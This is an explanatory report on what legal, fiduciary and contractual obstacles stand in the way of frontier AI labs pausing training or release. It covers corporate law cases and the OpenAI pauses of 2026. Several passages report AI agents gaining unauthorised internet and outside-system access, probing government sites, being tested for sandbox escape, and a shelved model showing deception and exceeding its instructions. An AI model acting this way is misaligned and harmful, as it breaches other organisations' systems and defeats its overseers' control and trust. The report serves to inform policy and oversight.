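# Legal and contractual limits on a frontier AI lab's freedom to pause

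## What would it mean for a lab to pause, and what could stand in its way?

A frontier AI lab ("lab") is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Five come up repeatedly in this report: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Labs need enormous amounts of computing capacity ("compute") to build these models, and they get much of it through long contracts with suppliers. Investors fund the labs, and customers pay to use the models.

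Labs have said that they might stop or delay work if it became too dangerous. Here, a pause means deliberately halting or delaying training, release or deployment for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the labs had all settled on a milder term, "pacing". A lab that pauses gives up or postpones income that other people's legal claims depend on. How much trouble those people can cause depends on exactly what the lab stops.

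### Four kinds of pause

A training pause stops the process that produces a new model, but it can be partial and need not leave the lab's computers idle. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes an example. The company halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

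In a release pause, the lab withholds a finished model. By then it has paid for training and earned little or nothing from the model. Release pauses also vary in degree. Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases.

Withdrawal means taking a model away from people who already use it. The lab gives up existing income and may break promises to customers who have built products on the model.

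The last kind is an exit, in which the lab ends frontier work. It could still sell older models or do safety research, but it would no longer be the business that investors paid for. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping in this sense. An exit may also need stockholder approval. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors can end a line of work themselves, but they need a stockholder vote to dissolve the company or sell substantially all of its assets.

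The table shows which legal or contractual limits could affect each kind of pause. A "tranche" is a part of a promised investment that the investor pays only on a set date or once a condition is met.

| Kind of pause | Stockholders | Funders | Compute suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Future products, and profits, come later | A tranche tied to a new model may slip | The lab still owes for capacity it has reserved | Usually no effect, unless the lab promised them the next model |
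| Release pause | The training cost brings in no income yet | A tranche tied to a launch or to revenue may slip | Little effect if the capacity can serve older models | Affects those with promised access |
| Withdrawal | Existing income falls | The lab may miss revenue targets or loan conditions | The lab needs less capacity but may owe the same | Breaks off a service they already pay for |
| Exit | The main reason for owning the shares goes | Later tranches may never arrive | The whole remaining commitment is at stake | Contracts for current and future models are at stake |

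One company can have several of these roles at once. The chipmaker Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help pay for it. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026, as Zinner (2026) recounted in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A long pause at Anthropic would affect Broadcom as a supplier and stockholder, and also as a lender if Anthropic had drawn on the financing.

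### Who can decide

Staff can make small pauses without involving the directors. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August 2026, monitoring tools alert internal safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

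The decision to make a long or very expensive pause goes to the chief executive and then to the board of directors. American corporate law gives the board the power to manage the company or oversee those who do, including the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. Stockholders do not normally vote on operating decisions such as when to train a model, but they, or others named in the company's charter, choose the directors.

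Who that is differs from lab to lab. The rules on directors' duties also differ, because they come from the state where the company is incorporated. Two of the five labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

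| Lab | Legal form | State of incorporation | Who chooses most of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group PBC) | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | PBC with shares on the Nasdaq exchange | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet Inc., an ordinary corporation | Delaware (Alphabet) | Alphabet's stockholders; its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes |
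| Meta | Ordinary corporation (Meta Platforms, Inc.) | Delaware | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Business within SpaceX, an ordinary corporation with shares on Nasdaq | Texas (SpaceX) | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, above all Elon Musk |

The rows date from different times. The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), dated 17 November, gives the same legal form. The OpenAI row reflects the structure the company adopted in October 2025, and the Alphabet and Meta rows describe those companies as they stood in 2025. Companies sometimes change their state of incorporation, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas. If Alphabet or Meta has moved since 2025, different rules would govern its directors.

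xAI needs a longer explanation, because much of what has been written about it is out of date. The law firm commentary Farrell Fritz's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, for instance, treats it as an independent benefit corporation. When SpaceX agreed to buy it on 31 January 2026, the company was X.AI Holdings Corp. of Nevada, as the opening of SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records. The purchase took effect on 2 February. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) relayed reports of a "reverse triangular merger", in which the buyer merges a shell company into the target and the target lives on as a subsidiary. By June SpaceX was using "xAI" to mean a successor company, X.AI Holdings LLC, in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026).

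The name then changed twice more. Musk had said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX, and in July it became SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). A new name does not dissolve a legal entity, so the LLC may still exist. This hardly matters for a pause, because SpaceX owns the business and its directors would make the decision. The Class B holders elect most of those directors.

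SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and its Class A shares carry one. Class B holds about 87% of all votes, based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the period to 30 September. SpaceX also mentioned a possible combination with Tesla in that report, so xAI's place in the corporate structure could change again.

### What the law asks of directors

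Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two main fiduciary duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation, not for their own benefit or someone else's.

Suppose a board reads a report from its safety staff, asks the finance chief what a three-month delay would cost, and votes to hold back a model. If a stockholder who thinks the delay foolish sues, the court applies the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects board decisions made in good faith by informed, disinterested directors. The judge looks at how the directors decided and whether they had a personal stake. If the judge finds no problem there, the judge does not consider whether the delay was wise. The presumption can fail if, for example, the directors voted without reading anything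 or most of them owned shares in a rival that stood to gain.

Directors rarely pay damages out of their own pockets, even when they are careless. Delaware lets a company include an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Since 2022 Delaware has also allowed a narrower clause for senior officers, which does not protect them against claims brought on the corporation's behalf. A chief executive who halts a project alone is therefore somewhat more exposed than the directors who later approve the halt.

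In a derivative suit, a stockholder brings a claim on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. In a direct suit, stockholders sue over a wrong done to themselves, such as the company denying them a vote or misleading them into buying shares, and they keep what they win. If a pause lowers profits, the loss falls first on the company and reaches stockholders only through the value of their shares, so a complaint about the decision to pause would normally have to be derivative.

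Not every stockholder can bring such a suit. Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation need no minimum stake to sue, but a 2025 Texas law lets companies require one of up to 3%, as Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explained. SpaceX's bylaws set the full 3%. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts that stake at roughly $37 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which leaves very few possible plaintiffs.

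The remedy the plaintiff seeks also matters. An exculpation clause blocks damages, which are money to make up for a loss, but not an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In corporate cases, courts use injunctions mostly to delay a merger or a vote. An order to restart a training run would be far more unusual, because a judge would have to supervise engineering work that the company's own board considered unsafe.

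Even a director with a perfect defense in court can lose their seat, because removal usually requires neither a judge nor any wrongdoing. Whoever holds the votes can generally replace directors simply over a disagreement, though some charters limit when and how.

### What happens when a lab breaks a contract

Contracts bind the company whether or not its directors acted properly, so even if the board won every stockholder suit over a pause, the lab might still owe a supplier billions of dollars.

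But a company that breaks a contract usually owes only money. American courts ordinarily award damages meant to put the other side where it would have been had the company kept its word. They order a party to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance, only when money would be a poor substitute, as with the sale of a particular piece of land. They are especially reluctant to order work they would have to supervise for years.

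If a lab agrees to rent computing capacity for $2 billion a year over five years and abandons the contract after the first year, the supplier can claim the remaining $8 billion, normally less what it saves or could reasonably earn by renting the machines to someone else. A court is very unlikely to order the lab to train a model on them. Some contracts are harsher and require the customer to pay the full price whether or not it uses the capacity. Either way, the company owes the money, and its directors do not become personally liable for it merely because they voted for the pause.

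So a contract seldom forbids a pause. It puts a price on one, and the lab has to be able to pay.

### Three ways a pause can fail

The board might be held liable for pausing, but only if someone entitled to sue overcomes the business judgment rule and then any exculpation clause. The fear of a lawsuit can sway directors long before a judgment does, since even a weak case takes time and money to defend. Still, corporate law protects directors more against this obstacle than against any other.

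The board might also be replaced, and the new directors might restart the work. Legal defenses matter little in this case. Much more depends on who can replace the directors, which is shown in the last column of the table of legal forms. At Meta or SpaceX, a pause is fairly safe from other investors if the controlling stockholder supports it, but unlikely to last if that stockholder opposes it. At OpenAI this power belongs to a nonprofit and at Anthropic to a trust, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

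Finally, the money might run out, even without a lawsuit or a vote, because the bills keep coming while income stalls. By Mowshowitz's count in October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Zinner reported the company's estimate that a share sale the following month added about $117 billion after costs. Together these sums cover a little under a third of the commitments. Compute contracts generally run for years, so the rest does not fall due at once, and a pause of a few weeks would have little effect on the company's finances. An exit, or a withdrawal that cut off most of its income, would strain them far more.

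Labs inside larger companies can more easily afford to pause. Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue, and SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. For a lab that earns most of its revenue by selling access to its own models, a long pause is likely to threaten its solvency well before it exposes its directors to liability.

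## Has a frontier lab ever paused, and did anyone sue?

At least one lab has paused training. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and a wider range of work for eleven days that September. The pauses followed a series of incidents in which models under training or testing gained unauthorized access to the internet or outside computer systems, including those of the AI startup Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back finished models.

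Whether anyone took legal action over these decisions is harder to establish, because many disputes never become public.

### The two-week pause announced in August

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by 20 July the company had suspended internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests did not catch. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then approved the remaining work piece by piece.

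The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was part of this wider slowdown. OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August, after it had ended, and gave no start or end date. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many workloads involving Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, did too. Those workloads had to meet a tougher security standard first, and OpenAI prioritized its safety and alignment research. Customers could still use its products throughout, according to Fortune's August report.

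OpenAI slowed down because of the incidents and because of evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's published safety policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Fortune noted that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing. Chief executive Sam Altman similarly wrote on X, in a post quoted by Axios, that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. That history would help in court, since directors who follow a policy they published in advance are hard to portray as careless or disloyal.

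It is less clear who gave the order. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its August announcement and did not attribute the decision to an executive or the board. It also did not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has requested release delays. The decision-maker's identity would matter to a plaintiff because officers are more exposed to damages than directors.

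OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a sum. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which continues after the pause and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### The eleven-day pause in September

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public heard about it on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to that same day, which would shorten the pause to six days. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped the affected work at once and extended the halt later.

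This pause covered more than the first. It included training, evaluation and any use of the latest models with tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). OpenAI's staff also couldn't use its most advanced models until training resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. ChatGPT and the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running normally.

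The trigger was an incident on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. As in August, OpenAI announced the wider halt in the company's name. Future pauses may begin with less deliberation, under the 30-minute alert procedure OpenAI announced in August. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had built a similar tool. If such a procedure stops a run, a court would probably examine the earlier decision to adopt the procedure.

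During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and blocked its frontier training from the internet before restarting, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute", so at least some of the computing capacity freed by the pause went into making training safer.

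However, OpenAI abandoned the training run involved in the incident, losing whatever it had spent on that run, and planned a new one with more safeguards. It also said the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. These accounts give no dollar figure for either loss.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again. On 28 September, with training still stopped, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop whenever the documentation was inadequate, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

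### Models held back from sale

Withholding a model is an older practice than pausing training. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months over fears of misuse. OpenAI had no significant product sales at the time, so the delay cost it little.

The companies in the 2026 cases had much more to lose. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer gives up less with a restricted release than it would with a complete one-year hold, because it can still charge the selected organizations for access and learn how the model behaves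 in use.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September the company had concluded that the model reached the Critical level, and it prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that ten days later Astra was on sale and so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The delay therefore postponed Astra's income by about a month at most, and a shortage of computing capacity limited how much OpenAI could have sold in any case.

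The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI cancelled it on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the costliest kind of release pause, because the company has paid to build a product that it never sells. OpenAI could still sell the older Astra model, which limited the damage.

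In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Yet the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had paused non-essential training, frozen the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic has also changed its published commitment to pause, so its conduct in 2026 may not predict what it would do next time.

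### Lawsuits and complaints

Neither Axios' 18 August report on the first pause nor Reuters' 23 October report on the second mentions a lawsuit, legal threat or complaint from an investor, supplier or customer. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because both are short news reports about safety measures and Reuters published just three weeks after training resumed.

Many disputes would not appear in the news. A stockholder can ask to inspect the company's records before deciding whether to sue, and contracts with suppliers and large customers often send disagreements to private negotiation or arbitration. Delaware courts also generally allow about three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, so a stockholder could still sue in 2029 over the September pause.

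Still, it is hard to see what anyone would have sued for. Customers kept the products they were paying for. Some may have been waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra, but a planned launch date gives them no claim unless a contract promised them the model. A supplier has no grounds for complaint while the lab pays its bills, and OpenAI gave no indication in August that it had stopped paying. Stockholders would have had to show that a delay of days or weeks harmed the company, then overcome the business judgment rule. Even a successful plaintiff might have recovered less than the case cost to bring.

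Public criticism mostly came from people who wanted the labs to do more. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) raised the possibility that a temporary pause would not be enough. Condon described pressure from lawmakers and technology experts to slow down. President Donald Trump disagreed and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but he was talking about national policy and rivalry with China. He did not threaten OpenAI with legal consequences for its decision.

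The incidents may be more likely than the pauses to lead to lawsuits. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its AI agents. Any claim those organizations have would be about what the agents did, and the pause would probably help OpenAI's defense.

### From eleven days to a year

These episodes show that a lab can, in practice, stop its most important training, announce the pause and restart while continuing to sell its existing models. OpenAI did this twice within about three months. Its contracts with investors and suppliers, whatever they require, did not prevent it.

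They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, partly because of the sums involved. If a lab rents computing capacity for $2 billion a year, as in the earlier example, leaving all of it idle would waste about $60 million over eleven days and the full $2 billion over a year. During a short pause, a lab can use the machines for other work, such as security testing or serving customers. It would struggle to fill a whole year that way, especially if its contracts kept adding capacity it had ordered for larger models.

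The length of a pause also matters because investors and lenders often check a company's progress at the end of a quarter or year. An eleven-day pause can fall between two checks without affecting either, but a year-long pause will run through several. A longer pause would also do more harm to sales. OpenAI could rely on sales of Astra after losing GPT-6.1 Astra, but Astra would be much less competitive once rivals had spent a year improving their products.

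The closest case to a longer test is OpenAI's largest planned run, which was still on hold on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. Even if the hold lasted until frontier training resumed on 1 October, that would add only a little over six weeks.

A limited pause evidently does not deter every investor. Anthropic's November share sale went ahead less than two months after 北京商报 reported that the company had paused non-essential training. But Anthropic was still developing and selling models, and buyers may have expected it to continue.

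A longer pause might also have different reasons. In August and September OpenAI was repairing its own research systems, and more incidents could have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. Its directors could defend both pauses as good for business without mentioning the wider public. A board would find it harder to justify a year-long pause to its stockholders if it stopped because society was unprepared for the next model, even though its own systems were secure and customers were eager to buy.

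## Could shareholders of an ordinary corporation sue over a pause?

Shareholders could sue, but a court would probably dismiss the suit early unless the directors had put in writing that they were sacrificing shareholders' money for someone else's benefit. Alphabet and Meta are the hardest cases because they are ordinary Delaware corporations. Unlike public benefit corporations, they have no duty to weigh a public benefit, and no nonprofit or trust chooses their directors.

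### What directors owe to stockholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for its stockholders. They can consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. The Delaware Supreme Court set this limit in *Revlon* (1986), allowing boards to consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Revlon's directors had favored one bidder for the cosmetics company partly because he promised to support the price of notes it had issued. The court held that this was disloyal because, once the directors had decided to sell Revlon for cash, helping its noteholders could no longer benefit the stockholders.

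The most thorough recent treatment of the doctrine is *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about Meta. James McRitchie, a stockholder, argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should run it for the good of the whole economy. He complained, for example, that Meta had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety but spent $44 billion in 2021 on buying back its own shares. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of other shares or participants in the economy.

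An AI catastrophe would harm almost every Meta stockholder, both personally and through their other investments. Under this ruling, Meta's directors can't justify a pause on that ground alone, because those losses don't come through Meta shares.

Directors can consider harm to the public if it would eventually hurt the company. Laster wrote that a company that becomes a "pariah" by profoundly harming the economy will not create lasting value for its stockholders, and that directors should consider this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agreed that directors have no duty to put investors' wider portfolios first. But it criticized the broad wording of Laster's opinion for casting doubt on directors' freedom to consider harm to outsiders.

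### How much freedom courts leave to directors

The most famous case on this subject is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had built up a huge surplus, but Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and planned to cut car prices and build an enormous new plant. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to block the new plant, because judges are not business experts. Deciding when to train a model is much more like deciding whether to build a plant than deciding whether to pay a dividend.

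*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is more helpful to a cautious board. The Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team that didn't play night games at home, and a minority stockholder claimed this was losing the team money. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the shares, refused to install lights because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because the stockholder hadn't alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges also suggested business reasons of their own, such as the effect of a declining neighborhood on attendance and on the value of the ballpark.

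Directors lost in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned 28.4% of the classified advertising site craigslist and had launched a competing site. Craigslist's other two stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, dominated its board and took several steps to limit eBay's influence. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains that the court let them stagger board elections but cancelled a share issue and a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes a stockholder who buys too many shares. The directors had argued that the pill protected craigslist's culture. *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010) says no Delaware court had previously examined whether protecting a culture could justify a pill that wasn't also meant to promote stockholder value.

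Chancellor William Chandler answered that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) noted that many commentators took this to mean that maximizing stockholders' wealth is a corporation's only lawful aim. But eBay was challenging attempts to weaken its own position as a stockholder, not craigslist's practice of giving most of its listings away. Courts examine such attempts more closely than everyday business decisions. A pause differs from them because it doesn't change anyone's shares or votes.

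Directors with a conflict of interest may have to prove in court that their decision was fair, as in *Trados* (2013). The board sold Trados, a translation software company, for $60 million. Preferred stockholders, who were first in line for payment, received about $52 million. Executives took nearly all the rest as bonuses, and common stockholders got nothing. Most of the directors had ties to the preferred stockholders or stood to receive bonuses, so the Court of Chancery put the burden of proof on them. They met it because the common stock had been worthless before the sale. If most of a lab's directors owned large stakes in a rival, they might have to prove at a full trial that a pause was fair.

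None of these courts made directors pay damages for an operating decision. The Michigan court ordered a dividend, the *Revlon* court blocked parts of a sale, and the craigslist court cancelled a share issue and a poison pill.

### A derivative suit, step by step

Suppose Meta's board stops training its largest model for six months, the share price falls, and a stockholder wants the directors to compensate the company.

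The stockholder would probably start by asking for the board's minutes. Delaware's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) confirms the right to inspect minutes and board papers for a proper purpose, but generally doesn't give stockholders access to directors' emails at this stage. The company can also require any complaint to incorporate all the records it provides, so the plaintiff can't quote one damaging line and leave out the rest.

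To have standing, a stockholder must have owned shares when the board approved the pause and must keep them throughout the case. Someone who bought shares after the price fell can't sue over the decision.

The claim belongs to the company, so the stockholder must either ask the board to bring it (known as making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. If the board refuses, courts rarely overrule it. To show futility, the stockholder must give specific reasons why at least half the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. A director may be unable to do so because they gained personally from the pause, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position.

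The suit would probably fail here. A pause that lowers the share price costs most directors money. Meta, for example, required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery.

If the case got further, the stockholder would have to overcome the presumption known as the business judgment rule. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff, or from experts the company chose with reasonable care. If the directors did so, the court would ask only whether they could rationally have believed the pause was good for the company.

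An exculpation clause would block damages against the directors even if they were grossly careless. It also makes the demand requirement harder for the plaintiff to satisfy. Directors who can't owe damages for carelessness don't face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, so the plaintiff has to allege disloyalty or bad faith from the start. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* doesn't extend this protection to officers in derivative suits, but a plaintiff bringing such a suit against the chief executive would still have to satisfy the demand requirement first.

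Finally, the stockholder would have to show how much the pause cost the company by estimating what an unfinished model would have earned and subtracting what any accidents the pause prevented would have cost.

### One pause, two sets of minutes

The directors' reasons matter because good faith depends on what they were actually trying to achieve. Imagine that an ordinary Delaware corporation pauses training for six months. In one version, the board records a risk to the company:

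> The safety team estimates a 5% chance that training under the current controls will lead to a major break-in at other organizations. The general counsel estimates that such a break-in would cost the company $100 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and government penalties. A six-month pause to improve the controls will cost $3 billion. The board concludes that pausing best protects the company's long-term value.

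In the other version, the board puts humanity first:

> The finance chief reports that a six-month pause will cost the company $3 billion and bring it no offsetting benefit. The board agrees, but approves the pause because it believes humanity's interest outweighs the stockholders'.

The company-risk minutes record an ordinary business decision. The expected loss from a break-in is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, so the pause pays for itself if it removes at least three-fifths of the risk. A court wouldn't check this arithmetic, and the directors could avoid liability even if the estimates turned out to be badly wrong.

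The humanity minutes give a plaintiff almost everything the first case lacks, because they record that the directors knowingly made the stockholders worse off to benefit others. The Delaware Court of Chancery described good faith as requiring directors to try to maximize the firm's value for its stockholders, so this looks like bad faith, and an exculpation clause doesn't cover bad faith. The directors who voted for the pause would therefore face a substantial likelihood of liability, which would excuse the stockholder from asking them to sue. The judges in the Cubs case could imagine a business reason for Wrigley's decision, but here the board has ruled one out.

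It's still uncertain whether these directors would ever have to pay damages. The legal scholars Jeffrey Gordon and Jack Coffee, whose articles Laster discussed in *McRitchie*, both thought that directors could safely act for diversified investors. Gordon relied on the business judgment rule, and Coffee added that exculpation clauses would protect independent directors who had credible reasons. Their arguments are reassuring for a board with mixed or unclear motives, but much less so for one that has written down that the company gets nothing in return.

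Directors can justify a pause in the minutes by citing risks to the company even if they also care about humanity, as long as they honestly believe the pause is good for the company. They can't invent that belief for the record. If a case survived the early stages, the plaintiff could obtain emails and question the directors under oath.

An honest board should usually find that pausing work on the most dangerous models is in the company's interest, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the lab that caused it. This business case is weaker if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, since pausing would keep the lab from being responsible for a disaster but might not prevent one. It is weakest for a model that is legal, secure and profitable but would put many people out of work. The directors could still cite a public backlash or future regulation, but they would need to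 believe that these threats were serious enough to justify a pause.

### When one person controls the company

Mark Zuckerberg could have the largest financial stake in avoiding an unnecessary pause at Meta. When McRitchie sued, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity, worth about $67.6 billion. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, he would lose nearly $7 billion. Delaware courts generally see a stake like this as aligning a controller's interests with those of the other stockholders, so Zuckerberg's support for a pause would not by itself make the decision suspect.

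Stockholders would have a stronger case against a pause at Meta if Mark Zuckerberg, its controlling stockholder, privately owned a competing lab that gained customers from the pause. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, as amended in 2025, covers acts that give a controlling stockholder a benefit the others don't share. It would protect the decision if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power from the board to reject the pause, approved it in good faith, knowing the relevant facts and without gross negligence. An informed, uncoerced vote of approval by the disinterested stockholders would also protect it, if the pause was conditional on that vote. Without either approval, the defendants would have to show that the pause was fair to the company and its stockholders.

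The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The decision was unanimous (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*).

Lawyers disagree about how many controllers the new rules cover. *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say) about Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (2025), by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argued that the older case law still applies to controllers who fall outside the statute's definition. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), on the same forum, called that claim "jaw-dropping". The dispute hardly matters at Meta, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and so clearly meets the definition. It could matter at Alphabet,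 where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority only together, and the statute treats them as a control group only if they have an agreement, arrangement or understanding.

The law also limits how a controller can use its power to replace a board that pauses. In *McRitchie*, Laster noted that controllers must not use their votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. The 2025 amendments removed damages for carelessness, so a plaintiff seeking money from a controller who forced a restart would have to prove something worse, such as bad faith. Directors who continued development despite clear warnings could face a separate claim for failing to oversee the company.

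### SpaceX and Texas law

A stockholder who objected to a pause at xAI would have to sue SpaceX's directors under Texas law, which makes such a suit much harder. SpaceX's bylaws require a 3% stake to sue, which was worth about $53 billion at the price in SpaceX's *S-1/A* of 3 June 2026. At the shares' peak later that month, which the National Law Review (2026) put at 67% above the offering price, the stake would have been worth nearly $90 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded before the listing that probably only Musk would own enough to sue, but the bylaws let stockholders combine their holdings, so several large funds might reach 3% together.

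A federal court in Texas has enforced a threshold like this in a dispute over a business policy. A holder of 100 shares in Southwest Airlines objected when the company ended free checked bags. Southwest's board adopted a 3% threshold soon after he complained, and the court dismissed his suit on 17 March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). Other courts could disagree, and SpaceX warned investors that its own threshold might face further challenges.

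Stockholders who reached 3% would have to bring the case in the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the corporation's interests. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

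The humanity minutes would be safer for the directors in Texas than in Delaware, though not completely safe. They would undermine the presumption that the directors were acting in the corporation's interests, and a plaintiff could call the deliberate sacrifice of $3 billion intentional misconduct. The directors could cite a Texas provision under which the code's rules on directors' duties do not prohibit an ordinary corporation's board from promoting a social purpose. If Musk supported the pause, the other stockholders would need to hold 3% of the company's stock between them, excluding his, before they could sue.

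## What does public benefit corporation law change?

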